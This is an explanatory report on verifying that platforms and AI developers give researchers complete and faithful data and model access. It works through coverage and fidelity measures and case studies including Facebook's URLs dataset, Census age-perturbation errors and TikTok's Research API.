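# Checking whether platforms and AI developers give researchers complete and faithful access

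## What complete and faithful access means

Research access is data, an interface or a model that a company makes available for outside study. People who study social media platforms mostly depend on it, as do people who study closed AI models, which developers run on their own servers and do not publish. The company, called the provider, holds the data or runs the model and decides what outsiders receive. Researchers therefore have to ask whether they received everything the provider promised and whether what they received is genuine. Platforms have delivered datasets that fell short of published totals, and safeguards on AI models have rerouted or weakened some requests.

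### Forms of access

A platform can give researchers a delivered dataset, which is one or more files that its staff prepare. It can offer a data API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program query the platform's servers and get matching records back. It can also run a searchable public archive, a website where anyone can look up items such as political advertisements. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's platform law, describe a fourth arrangement, a secure environment where researchers analyse data that never reach their own machines. The provider may operate that environment itself.

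AI developers usually supply a model API, through which the researcher sends a prompt and the developer's servers return an answer. Some also offer a fine-tuning service, where the researcher uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model further on them, and the researcher can then query the result. *Structured access* (2022) was an early argument for keeping models behind interfaces like these. In the extreme form of this approach, users cannot see the model's inner workings and so cannot copy or modify it. The paper also suggests that a researcher could send in an analysis tool for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results.

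Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three grades. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including the ability to fine-tune it. What developers sell does not always fit these grades. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that many developers offer fine-tuning through their ordinary APIs, so a researcher can sometimes alter a model without seeing its internals.

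Providers have real reasons to limit access, since platform data contain personal information and deeper access makes a model easier to steal or misuse. But the same limits keep researchers from seeing what has been left out. A researcher can't notice a missing record without already knowing that it should be there. Financial auditors have long had this problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US body that oversees auditors, warns that confirming the debts recorded in a company's books cannot reveal unrecorded debts, and that an auditor could examine every item and still miss a misstatement.

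Query interfaces make this problem worse. *Seeing in the dark*, an article on data access under the Digital Services Act, points out that APIs and keyword searches give narrow samples and require researchers to know what to search for. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that the law does not require platforms to make their data catalogues exhaustive, so a list of available datasets helps only partly. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of AI models often get limited information that they cannot verify.

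### Completeness and fidelity in data

Completeness is whether everything the provider says is included is in fact included. Let $U$ be the set of records that the provider claims to cover and $S$ the set that it supplies, after the researcher has removed duplicates. The coverage rate is

$$C = \frac{|S \cap U|}{|U|}$$

that is, the share of the claimed records that actually arrived. Statisticians call a shortfall under-coverage. Eurostat's *Glossary:Coverage* (2021) pairs it with over-coverage, the inclusion of items that do not belong, and the University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry for survey researchers, also counts units that appear twice. This is why a simple row count is a poor check: a file can have exactly the right length because duplicates have filled the holes.

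Suppose a video platform gives a researcher a file and describes it as every public comment from March that mentions vaccines. The platform holds 1,000,000 such comments, and the file contains 900,000 of them, with no duplicates and no comments that don't fit the description, so $C = 0.9$. False medical claims appear in 2% of the comments in the file and 20% of the 100,000 missing ones. The researcher therefore reports 2%, when the true figure for all 1,000,000 comments is 3.8%.

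The size of the error follows from the coverage rate. If $\bar{y}_S$, $\bar{y}_M$ and $\bar{y}_U$ are the averages among the supplied records, the missing records and all of them together, then

$$\bar{y}_S - \bar{y}_U = (1 - C)(\bar{y}_S - \bar{y}_M)$$

Here that is 0.1 × (2% − 20%), or minus 1.8 percentage points. This error does not shrink as the file grows, so ten times as many comments with the same pattern of loss would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. If the platform had lost comments by chance, the second factor would be close to zero and the loss would do little harm. Records are "missing not at random" when their absence is related to the thing being measured, and this relation distorts results more than the number of missing rows does.

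Completeness in this sense concerns only what the provider claims to supply. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of errors in research on online behaviour, distinguishes the target population, the people a researcher wants to learn about, from the people on a platform. Even a complete file of comments cannot represent people who never comment, and the researcher has to address that gap. *TED-On* also notes that some interfaces supply what the provider describes as a "random sample". In that case, a researcher has to test whether the provider chose the records randomly, as well as whether the number of records is right.

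Fidelity is whether the data a provider supplies match the real data, or whether the model it supplies is the one it says it is. Data are faithful if each record matches the platform's own systems, so a comment, for example, should have the same text, date and view count in both. Fidelity is separate from coverage, since a file with a coverage rate of 1 can have the wrong view count in every row, and a file missing a tenth of the records can be accurate in every row it contains.

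### Fidelity in models

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so two different answers are not enough to show that the model has changed.

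What identifies the model's behaviour is its output distribution, the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so engineers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

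$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the logarithm of that probability is called the log probability. Some APIs report log probabilities for all or some tokens, and others return only text. A researcher who gets only text can't look at the distribution directly. Llama 3, an openly published model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a researcher who samples 250-token answers to a single prompt sees only a few of roughly $10^{1277}$ possible answers.

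Fidelity then has a compact definition. The model is faithful if

$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt and every answer, where the left side describes what the provider's servers return and the right side describes the model that the provider says it is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the question in nearly this form, with one addition: they draw prompts from a chosen collection and ask whether the two distributions agree over that collection.

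The gap between two models at a prompt is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign to each answer. It is 0 when the models behave identically and 1 when they have no answer in common. If a provider alters the model's behaviour on only a fraction $f$ of a researcher's prompts, the average gap across all the prompts cannot exceed $f$. For example, serving an entirely different model on 1% of the prompts produces an average gap of at most 0.01. A researcher whose prompts never touch the affected subject will correctly measure a gap of zero on those prompts.

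Stating the claim precisely is harder than it looks, because several things besides the original weights shape an answer:

- A snapshot is a saved version of a model at one point in its training or release history. Two snapshots can go by the same product name.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save cost, which slightly changes the answers.
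- A system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider or an application places ahead of the user's text, often out of the user's sight.
- A classifier is an automated check that sorts requests or answers, for example to flag risky topics. Depending on its verdict the provider may block an answer or produce it some other way.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that a deployed system typically combines a core model with smaller models and other software. Harrington and Vermeulen add that a system may have many filters in place at once and that these can change quickly, so a version number alone does not identify exactly what a researcher is studying. Gao and colleagues observe that companies serving a model may quantize or fine-tune it without notifying users.

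Completeness also applies to model access, where it is simpler. When a provider has promised three snapshots, log probabilities and a setting that turns the classifiers off, access is complete if the researcher receives all of them. Whether the setting actually turns the classifiers off is a question of fidelity.

### Four explanations for one gap

The 100,000 comments may be missing because of an accidental error. For example, the platform's export program could have timed out on the longest discussion threads without anyone noticing.

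The provider may have stated in the notes that came with the file that it excludes comments moderators had removed. That is a declared restriction, so the claimed set is now 900,000 comments and the coverage rate is 1, meaning the provider delivered everything it claimed to. The researcher may still have the wrong material for the study, but will know that from the notes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of AI developers' openness, applies the same principle to models by crediting a developer for access with usage limits, as long as the limits are transparent.

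Suppose a platform's lawyers hold back comments from users who had asked for deletion, and no one tells the researcher. This is an undeclared restriction, even if the lawyers' reasons are defensible. It becomes deliberate deception if staff remove comments because of what they would show and assure the researcher that the file is complete. "Concealment" covers both, and they can be hard to tell apart, since silence about an exclusion comes close to a false statement when the file is labelled "every public comment". An accidental error also becomes an undeclared restriction once the provider finds it and decides to say nothing.

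The researcher has the same 900,000 rows in all four cases, so can't tell from the rows alone which case is true. The same problem arises with models. If a model answers chemistry questions worse than expected, the cause might be a faulty software update, a filter the developer has announced, an unannounced filter, or a weaker model that the developer serves to accounts it recognises as evaluators.

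Dated documentation can establish whether the company declared a restriction. The pattern of missing data gives only a weak hint about whether the company knew of the loss or intended it. A gap that follows a file-size limit suggests a fault, while one that follows a topic suggests a choice. But in the example, the longest threads might well be the ones where people argue over false medical claims, so a technical fault that dropped long threads would look like censorship. Evidence of what people at the company knew and intended mostly has to come from inside the company.

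According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit lasting a few weeks with black-box API access cannot detect any intentional concealment. One lasting months, with internal documents and staff interviews, can expose negligence and cherry-picked results but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. Only continuous verification of hardware, software and staff could catch deliberate deception reliably, and they judged that infeasible at the time of writing. A sensible researcher therefore reports the discrepancy first and its explanation separately. Similarly, an older US auditing rule, the PCAOB's *AU350 fn2*, allowed the word "misstatement" to cover both errors and fraud.

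### Why a check needs a reference

A reference is an independent source against which a researcher compares the supplied access, such as a published total or a trusted copy of a model. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) argue formally in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that only a reference works against a determined provider. They imagine an auditor who tests a decision system for discrimination through the company's own interface. The company knows the queries and the pass mark. It serves the real system's answers if they pass, and otherwise looks for any set of answers that would pass and serves those. In that case, the auditor correctly measures the substitute, not the real system. Further queries to the same interface do not help, because the substitute's answers can be consistent with one another.

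The argument assumes a clever adversary who knows the test. Real failures are often clumsier, and a researcher with no outside source can still notice a file with no data for two days or inconsistent results from an API. But single-source checking cannot show that a provider is giving honest access, because a consistent fake would also produce a clean result.

The reference data can contain errors, but the researcher has to know the error rate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues test their method on census data, using an outside source that infers people's gender from their names and is right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor looks for clearly more than that. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method caught manipulation 70% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the protection disappears if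 the company supplies the error rate, because it can then pass off its manipulation as expected error.

The secrecy of an auditor's checks matters as well as their independence. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that a company that knows the auditor's benchmark can choose a model that satisfies both the benchmark and the fairness test, if such a model exists. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses "canaries", which are check items the auditor plants among ordinary queries, and measures their secrecy as the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from an ordinary query.

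Sometimes researchers have no outside source to check against, because the only copy of a closed model's weights may be on the provider's servers. They can instead rely on a commitment by the provider that someone can later test. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), a company may show the auditor one model and then switch to another, but the auditor can repeat the old queries, and any changed answer exposes the switch. The paper deals with systems that always give the same answer to the same input, so for a language model the auditor has to compare distributions of answers. The company can still change its behaviour on any query the auditor did not ask. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes a stronger commitment, in which the model's owner proves to researchers which version they evaluated.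 A total that a platform has published for investors or regulators can also work as a commitment, because the platform can no longer adjust that number to fit the file it sends to a researcher, even though it produced the number itself.

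## Delivered datasets checked against published totals

Researchers used Facebook's link-sharing dataset for about a year and a half before one of them compared it with another Facebook publication and found that a large part of the data was missing. The US Census Bureau's public samples had wrong ages for older people for years before three economists and demographers compared them with the Bureau's own tables. In both cases, the provider had already published the figures needed to find the problem, so no inside information was required.

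### The Facebook URLs dataset

Social Science One is a research consortium that two academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, devised so that companies could share data with scholars without controlling what the scholars published. Facebook first promised it data in April 2018, according to Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020). Facebook released the data in February 2020. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take about two months and that it took twenty. They attributed most of the delay to Facebook's increasingly conservative reading of privacy law. The company had just been fined five billion dollars after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

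The dataset held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million URLs (web addresses) that people had shared on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019. For each URL, it gave any fact-check results and counts of the people who had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020), the dataset's documentation, explains that these counts were broken down by month, country, age and gender. Counts for US users were also broken down by "political page affinity", a score from −2 (left) to 2 (right) that Facebook worked out from the pages a person followed. For example, one row might give the number of conservative American women aged 18 to 24 who clicked on a particular article in January 2018.

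Facebook said from the start that it had altered the data in two ways to protect privacy. It added random noise to the counts and left out any link that fewer than about 100 people had shared publicly.

Researchers worked with the data only on Facebook's servers, which made changes to it harder to check. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) reported in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that Facebook had updated the dataset at least once since first describing it, and that they could not verify exactly what had changed because they had kept no earlier copy.

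### The missing users

About half of Facebook's US users had no political page affinity score, because Facebook could not detect a political leaning in their behaviour. The dataset left these people out, so its US figures for clicks, views and shares covered only the other half, though Facebook had described the data as covering all users.

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the omission in 2021. That August, Facebook published a *Widely Viewed Content Report* on the most popular material in US users' feeds, having withheld an earlier edition. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* recounts that Giglietto compared the published report with the Social Science One data and the two did not match. Both sets of numbers came from Facebook, but the omission affected only one of them, so comparing them exposed it.

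Facebook acknowledged the error on 10 September 2021. It apologised by email and on a conference call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021), a trade summary of the press coverage. A spokeswoman blamed a "technical error" and said the company had told affected partners proactively. Facebook told the researchers that only about 30% of them relied on the US data, and that a corrected version would take weeks because the dataset was so large.

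Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that some of the researchers were not reassured. They spoke of months of lost work and doctorates at risk, and one raised the possibility that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. Cody Buntain of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told the press that the group "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

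The omission was probably an accident. The structure of the dataset suggests an innocent explanation. If a program sorts US users into five political groups and then adds the groups up, it leaves anyone without a score out of the total. This is a guess, since "technical error" could mean many things. The direction of the error is better evidence. The missing users clicked on fake news less than the others did, so leaving them out made Facebook look worse than it was. A company trying to improve its image would be unlikely to remove those users. Facebook could still have wanted to make the research unreliable in general, but there is no positive evidence of that.

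### How the omission biases a result

Suppose a platform has two equally large groups of users, and each group clicks on 100 million links in a month. The delivered file covers only the first group.

| | Clicks | Clicks on false news | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included users | 100 million | 10 million | 10% |
| Excluded users | 100 million | 2 million | 2% |
| All users | 200 million | 12 million | 6% |

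A researcher using the file reports 10%, but the true figure is 6%. The coverage rate, counted in clicks, is 0.5, so the formula for coverage bias gives (1 − 0.5) × (10% − 2%), or 4 percentage points. The excluded clicks are missing not at random, because the excluded users click on false news far less often.

The researcher cannot easily correct for this. They can weight the data, counting some groups more heavily until the file matches the population's mix of ages and genders, but this helps only if excluded users behave like included users of the same age and gender. People without a detectable political leaning may well behave differently.

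Now suppose the platform's annual report gives a total of 200 million clicks for that month. The researcher can then tell that half of the clicks are missing, but not how many of those went to false news. The true share could be anywhere from 5%, if none of them did, to 55%, if all of them did. To narrow that range, the researcher needs a second published figure, such as total clicks on false news, or a separate sample that includes the missing people.

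### What the 100-share rule did

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, had already used a separate sample to find a different distortion in the same dataset, caused by the rule Facebook had declared. They wanted to measure what share of clicks on Facebook went to fake news. They counted a link as fake news if it led to any of 624 sites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. Links to more than 9,000 sites on a second list counted as other news, and all remaining links counted as "not news".

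For comparison, the team used a panel run by the market research company Nielsen, which records every page that a representative group of Americans visits on a desktop computer. Since late 2018, Facebook had tagged the address of each link opened from its site, so the team could identify visits that began there. In a random sample of 1,000 of these links from December 2018, fake news received 2.5% of clicks, compared with 10% in Facebook's dataset for the same month.

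Allen and her co-authors suspected the 100-share rule and tested this by looking up each Nielsen link in Facebook's dataset. The dataset contained 84% of the fake news links, but only 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. People seem to share fake news publicly more readily than, say, a shop's product page, so fake news links reach the 100-share threshold more often.

These match rates are enough to reproduce the distortion by hand. Of 100 clicks in the Nielsen proportions, about 2.5 go to fake news, 24 to other news and 74 to everything else. Keeping 84% of the first group, 50% of the second and 23% of the third leaves 2.1, 12 and 17 clicks. Fake news then makes up 2.1 of about 31 clicks, or 7%. So the rule raises the measured share of fake news from 2.5% to 7%, even though it doesn't select links by whether they are news. When the team applied a similar threshold using CrowdTangle,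 a Facebook-owned tool that counted shares by public pages, groups and profiles, they also got 7%.

Facebook then checked the finding on its complete records. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Facebook investigation appendix*, report that company researchers counted public shares of links that fact-checkers had rated false. The threshold about doubled the percentage of all public shares that went to these links, from 0.091% to 0.185%. It cut the number of links from 16.2 billion to 38.2 million and removed about half of all public shares, but kept 30.3 million of the 30.5 million shares of links rated false.

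Facebook's check is also flawed, because it exaggerates the effect of the threshold. As Bailey and colleagues point out, the company's fact-checking concentrates on posts that are already spreading widely. A false link with a dozen shares will therefore usually have no rating and count as an ordinary link, which makes false links look more widely shared than they are. The Nielsen comparison does not have this flaw, since it classified whole sites.

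### Which conclusions survived

The study appeared in July 2021, a few weeks before Facebook admitted that users were missing from the data. Allen, Mobius and colleagues therefore had to check whether their result about a declared restriction was partly caused by an undeclared one. Facebook's academic partnerships team offered them early access to the corrected data, and they reran the analysis in a 2022 addendum to the research note.

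| December 2018 | Nielsen, all links | Nielsen, links also in Facebook's dataset | Facebook dataset, original | Facebook dataset, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 39% | 38% | 36% |
| Not news | 74% | 55% | 52% | 57% |

The main conclusion held, as the dataset still overstated fake news, though by a factor of about three instead of four. The corrected figure of 7% also matches what the threshold alone should produce. The missing half of the population had caused the gap between 7% and 10% that the original paper left unexplained. The gap was in print before Giglietto's discovery, but nobody recognized its cause at the time, and it might have come from differences such as Nielsen's lack of mobile users. If the two halves of the population clicked equally often, the fall from 10% to 7% implies that the excluded users sent about 4% of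 their clicks to fake news.

The direction of the error is more certain than its size. A share of 2.5% in a sample of 1,000 links means roughly 25 fake news links, and chance alone could move that count by about ten either way. With the corrected data, the true overstatement could plausibly be from twofold to more than fourfold.

Facebook's announced threshold raised this estimate from 2.5% to 7%, a larger distortion on these numbers than the further rise to 10% caused by the omission Facebook had not noticed. King and Persily had warned in the release announcement that censoring data in this way amounts to selection bias, but researchers mostly discussed the noise.

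The rule affects other comparisons too. Allen and colleagues warn against comparing fake news across countries, since a link in India can reach 100 shares much more easily than one in a small country. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a later paper on the same dataset, found that the rule also distorts comparisons over time. The monthly volumes of links, shares and comments follow nearly the same path from 2017 to 2021 in 46 very different countries. The paper attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered every link's chance of reaching the threshold. A researcher could easily mistake the pattern for a worldwide change in people's behaviour.

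For studies of US users, the effect of the omission depends on the question. Bailey and colleagues found that older and more conservative users saw more potential misinformation. Two weeks after presenting the paper, they added a note saying that the results covered only the half of US users with a political score. The omission matters little for their comparison of liberals with conservatives, which needs such scores anyway, but it could distort their comparison by age, because older people with no detectable leaning might behave quite differently from those with one. Studies of other countries were unaffected, since only US users had scores. Researchers still use the dataset. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) draws on it for 130,448 widely circulated links.

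Allen and colleagues also proposed a less restrictive way to protect privacy. For links below the threshold, Facebook could supply the website's name and hide the rest of the address. This would keep a photo album private while letting researchers count every click on a news site. They doubted that lowering the threshold would be enough, because most of the distortion in their CrowdTangle data appeared between zero shares and one.

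### Wrong ages in US census samples

The Census Bureau uses the same surveys to produce tables of totals, such as the number of women aged 65, and public use microdata samples (PUMS files), which contain anonymised individual records that researchers can analyse as they like. The tables usually draw on far more records than the samples, and the Bureau alters the samples to stop anyone from identifying people in them.

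One of these alterations, age perturbation, went wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Correction and Re-Release of the 2003, 2004, and 2005 ACS* describes it as randomly adjusting the reported ages of some people. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, tested the result by estimating the population at each age from the samples and dividing by the published count. For the 2000 census, the two figures agreed to within 1.5% at every age from 0 to 64 but diverged from 65 upwards. The sample estimate for women aged 65 was 895,052, about 17% below the published count of 1,079,328 (the paper's summary puts the largest errors at 15%).

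The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey, had the same fault from 2003 to 2006. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex Ratios in the 2003 through 2006 ACS* acknowledges that the 2006 tables had 88 men for every 100 women at ages 65 and 66, while the public sample had 98. In the 2003 and 2004 samples, men of that age outnumbered women, which is implausible because men die younger.

This matters beyond the study of sex ratios, because the edit had moved real people to the wrong age or possibly the wrong sex, along with their jobs and marriages. The samples understated how many 65-year-olds were working and overstated the figure for women over 70, presumably because some of those women were really in their sixties. Women's marriage rates dip at 65 and jump at 68 in the 2006 file, whereas they fall smoothly with age in the sound 2007 file. Alexander and colleagues concluded that the women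 still listed as 65 were not a representative group either, and that researchers could trust the affected files only if they grouped everyone over 65 together.

The Bureau responded slowly and in stages. After the researchers alerted it in 2008, it added a note to the 2000 census documentation that October, mentioning "some abnormal ratios" of men to women. It added a similar note for the yearly survey in April 2009. The notes were in places where users might not look, and they made the fault sound narrower than it was. Alexander and colleagues accepted some blame for the narrow wording, since they had stressed sex ratios when they first described the problem. The Bureau said it would not reissue the 2000 files, because comparing a corrected version with the faulty one might let someone work out the privacy technique. For much the same reason, it refused to explain exactly what had gone wrong.

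The U.S. Census Bureau later changed its mind about most of the files. It released corrected ages for 2006 in December 2009 and for the other affected census and yearly survey samples in December 2010, according to *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* by IPUMS, a project that distributes census data to researchers. Alexander and colleagues, who were outside the Bureau, also corrected its account of the error. The 2009 version of the Bureau's note, *Sex Ratios in the 2000 through 2006 ACS*, listed the yearly files from 2000 onwards as faulty. Alexander and colleagues found the earliest of those files to be sound, and the Bureau's current note starts at 2003.

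The Bureau made this error unintentionally, while applying a privacy practice it had disclosed. Users knew that the Bureau altered records, but not how or how much, so they could tell whether the privacy edits were working correctly only by comparing the released data with another source.

### Noise of a known size and synthetic records

Facebook's noise worked differently. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing data in which the presence or absence of any one item makes little difference to what comes out. In Facebook's case the item was a single action, such as one person's click on one link. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that differ by one action, and $M$ is the randomised procedure that produces the release, then for every set of possible releases $R$

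$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that the provider chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, no release is more than about 11% likelier with the click than without it, so someone who sees the release can learn very little about whether the click happened.

Providers usually meet the standard by adding random numbers to the counts. The protection does not depend on keeping the method secret, so a provider can publish how much noise it added. The Census Bureau could not disclose the equivalent for its age perturbation. It has since moved to a newer method, after an internal team showed that personal details of more than 100 million people could be reconstructed from its 2010 data, as the Associated Press' *Potential privacy lapse in 2010 census data* reported.

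A researcher who knows the size of the noise can allow for it. The random additions are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel in a large sum. If a platform adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of 10,000 cells, the noise in their total has a standard deviation of only 1,000. If the cells add up to 1,000,000 but the published total is 2,000,000, the gap is 1,000 times that standard deviation, and the researcher can rule out noise as the cause.

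Noise does more harm in some other calculations. Suppose a researcher uses the number of views of each link to predict another variable, and the true view counts have a variance of 400 while the noise adds 100. The noise then weakens the measured relationship to 400/500, or 80%, of its real strength. Because the provider has published the variance of the noise, the researcher can divide by 0.8 and recover the right figure on average. King and Persily's group developed methods and software for such corrections.

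Facebook added a random number with a typical size of 5 to each link's share count before applying the 100-share cut-off, so a link with 95 public shares had about an 18% chance of being included.

A margin of error that allows only for declared noise does not account for other errors, such as missing data. Bailey and colleagues estimated that US users viewed Fox News links between 22.2 and 22.3 billion times. Half of the US users were missing from the data, so the true number could have been billions above this narrow range.

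A provider can go further than adding noise and release synthetic data. It fits a statistical model to the true records and uses it to generate artificial ones, so no row has to describe a real person. The corrected census ages may be an example. IPUMS found that almost every age of 65 and over had changed in the new files, and inferred that the Bureau had imputed the ages or used synthetic methods.

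Synthetic records reproduce only the patterns that their makers built into the model that generates them. If the model includes the link between age and income and the link between age and marriage, a researcher can study either. If it omits the effect of marriage on income among people of the same age, the file will show no such effect, however strong it is in reality. The researcher would then publish a finding of "no relationship" that resulted from the model's omission.

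### Validation and verification servers

One remedy is to let researchers test their results on the true records without seeing those records. With a validation server, a researcher develops an analysis on the altered file, then submits the same program to a machine that holds the originals. The researcher receives the true result once it has passed a privacy check. A verification server reveals less, because it runs the analysis on both versions and returns only a measure of how far the results differ. In the invented example above, a researcher who had found 10% might ask whether the true figure was within one percentage point of that. The server would report that it was not, so the researcher would know not to publish the finding.

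Even answers this brief can leak information. Someone who can get the average income of 50 people, and then the average for the same group without their neighbour, can work out the neighbour's income. Operators therefore have to refuse questions about small or overlapping groups, limit the number of questions, or add noise to the answers.

Facebook's check for Allen and colleagues was a one-off version of this, done by staff, and it shows why a standing service would be better. Citing privacy, the staff would not analyse clicks below the threshold or apply an outside team's list of websites, so they used public shares and their own fact-check ratings instead. The result supported the study but answered a slightly different question. Although the staff were working with the full records, they did not discover the missing US users, because they were counting shares of each link and the omission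 concerned whose actions the dataset included.

Either kind of server also uses only the records the provider has loaded. If those records had lacked the same half of US users, the server's result would have matched the researcher's.

### Errors that a published total can miss

A total can be right while everything beneath it is wrong. The Bureau's own figures for the faulty 2006 sample show this:

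| 2006 | Published table | Public sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 65–66 | 2,382,333 | 2,176,246 | −8.7% |
| Women aged 67–69 | 3,146,519 | 3,305,076 | +5.0% |
| Everyone aged 65 and over | 37,191,004 | 37,193,887 | +0.01% |

Someone who had checked only the number of people over 65 would have found a nearly perfect match, because the edit had moved people between ages without removing them, and the gains and losses cancelled out. A researcher therefore needs published figures about as detailed as the planned analysis, and providers don't always publish them.

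A gap between two totals may also come entirely from differences in what they count. Facebook's dataset counted each person once per link, while CrowdTangle counted every share, but only those by public pages, groups and profiles.

The most serious limit of this check is that it can miss an error shared by the file and the published total. One example is the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey that the Census Bureau uses for its income and poverty figures. IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files* reports that the Bureau began perturbing ages in August 2002 and that, in this survey, it altered the internal files behind its own reports and tables as well as the public files. A researcher who checked the public file against those tables would have been using tables that were also based on wrong ages.

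Alexander and colleagues found the fault by comparing the ratio of men to women at ages 65 and 66 in the Current Population Survey with the ratio in the American Community Survey's published tables, which used unperturbed ages. The two surveys agreed to within sampling error until 2003, but from 2004 the Current Population Survey showed too many men in most years. At ages 62 to 64, which the faulty edit did not affect, the surveys agreed throughout, so a general difference between them could not explain the discrepancy.

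The Bureau decided not to reissue the 147 files already in circulation. It had compared the altered ages with the true ones and found only a few significant differences in income and poverty, most of them small. Researchers who need the true ages can apply to use them inside the Bureau's secure data centres.

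## Research interfaces compared with what users see

A delivered file doesn't change, so a researcher can check it against a published table years later. An API, however, builds a new answer to each query from systems that the platform keeps changing, and platforms don't publish totals for queries such as "videos from March that mention the election". Researchers therefore usually compare API results with what ordinary users see on the platform. Much of the recent work concerns TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, whose owners offer research interfaces partly because European law now requires access to public data.

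A record can go missing or change at several points on its way to a researcher:

- Eligibility rules set which accounts and posts the interface covers at all. TikTok's Research API, for example, leaves out users under 18.
- The search function picks the records that match a query, and may miss some.
- Some interfaces then return only a sample of the matches.
- Each record comes with a fixed set of metadata fields, such as its date and view count. A field can be absent, out of date or wrong.
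- Request limits cap how many records a researcher can collect in a day or a week.

To outside researchers, a post lost at any of these points looks much like one its author deleted. Much of the work in each audit is telling the two apart.

### Donated viewing histories

TikTok users can download a record of the videos they have watched and donate it to researchers. Researchers can use the links in the record to identify videos those users saw, without relying on the research interface.

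In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, working with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, requested metadata from the API for videos from about 260,000 donated links. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of the videos and gave no error code to explain why. The team then scraped TikTok, using a program to read its public web pages as a visitor would. About 36% of the 70,239 videos were deleted, private or visible only to friends. Nearly all the others were still public.

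Some of those losses came from how the team had batched its requests. The API accepts up to 100 video IDs per request, and the team had used full batches because TikTok allows only 1,000 requests a day. If a batch contained a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes dropped public videos from the same batch as well. The team recovered around 12,000 videos by requesting them in new batches. It then began requesting each of the remaining 32,000 or so individually on two consecutive days, which would take about 64 days in total. This recovered few more videos, and by 16 May 2025, when the team paused to write up, it had reconfirmed 18,961 as unavailable.

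The report's percentages give roughly this breakdown of the whole donation:

| What happened to the donated links | Videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| API returned metadata at the first attempt | 190,000 | 73% |
| API returned metadata after further attempts | 12,000 | 5% |
| Video no longer public | 25,000 | 10% |
| Public but unavailable: Canadian creators and advertisements | 17,500 | 7% |
| Public but unavailable: no explanation found | 15,000 | 6% |

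The last two rows add up to 12.46%, the "one in eight" in the report's summary. About a quarter of that is Canadian videos, which TikTok's documentation says the API excludes. Advertisements account for a similar amount, and the team found no stated reason for their absence. The unexplained part is closer to one in seventeen. Some of it may come from creators under 18, another declared exclusion, but a random check showed that age was not the only cause.

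The Canadian rule also excludes some accounts whose listed region is not Canada. The team found 163 accounts that had at least five videos in the donated data and none in the API. TikTok's metadata placed 90 of them in Canada. Several of the other 73 also belonged to Canadians, so researchers can't tell from the region field whom TikTok has excluded. The API also lacked 32 videos that TikTok itself had posted, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the proposed US ban.

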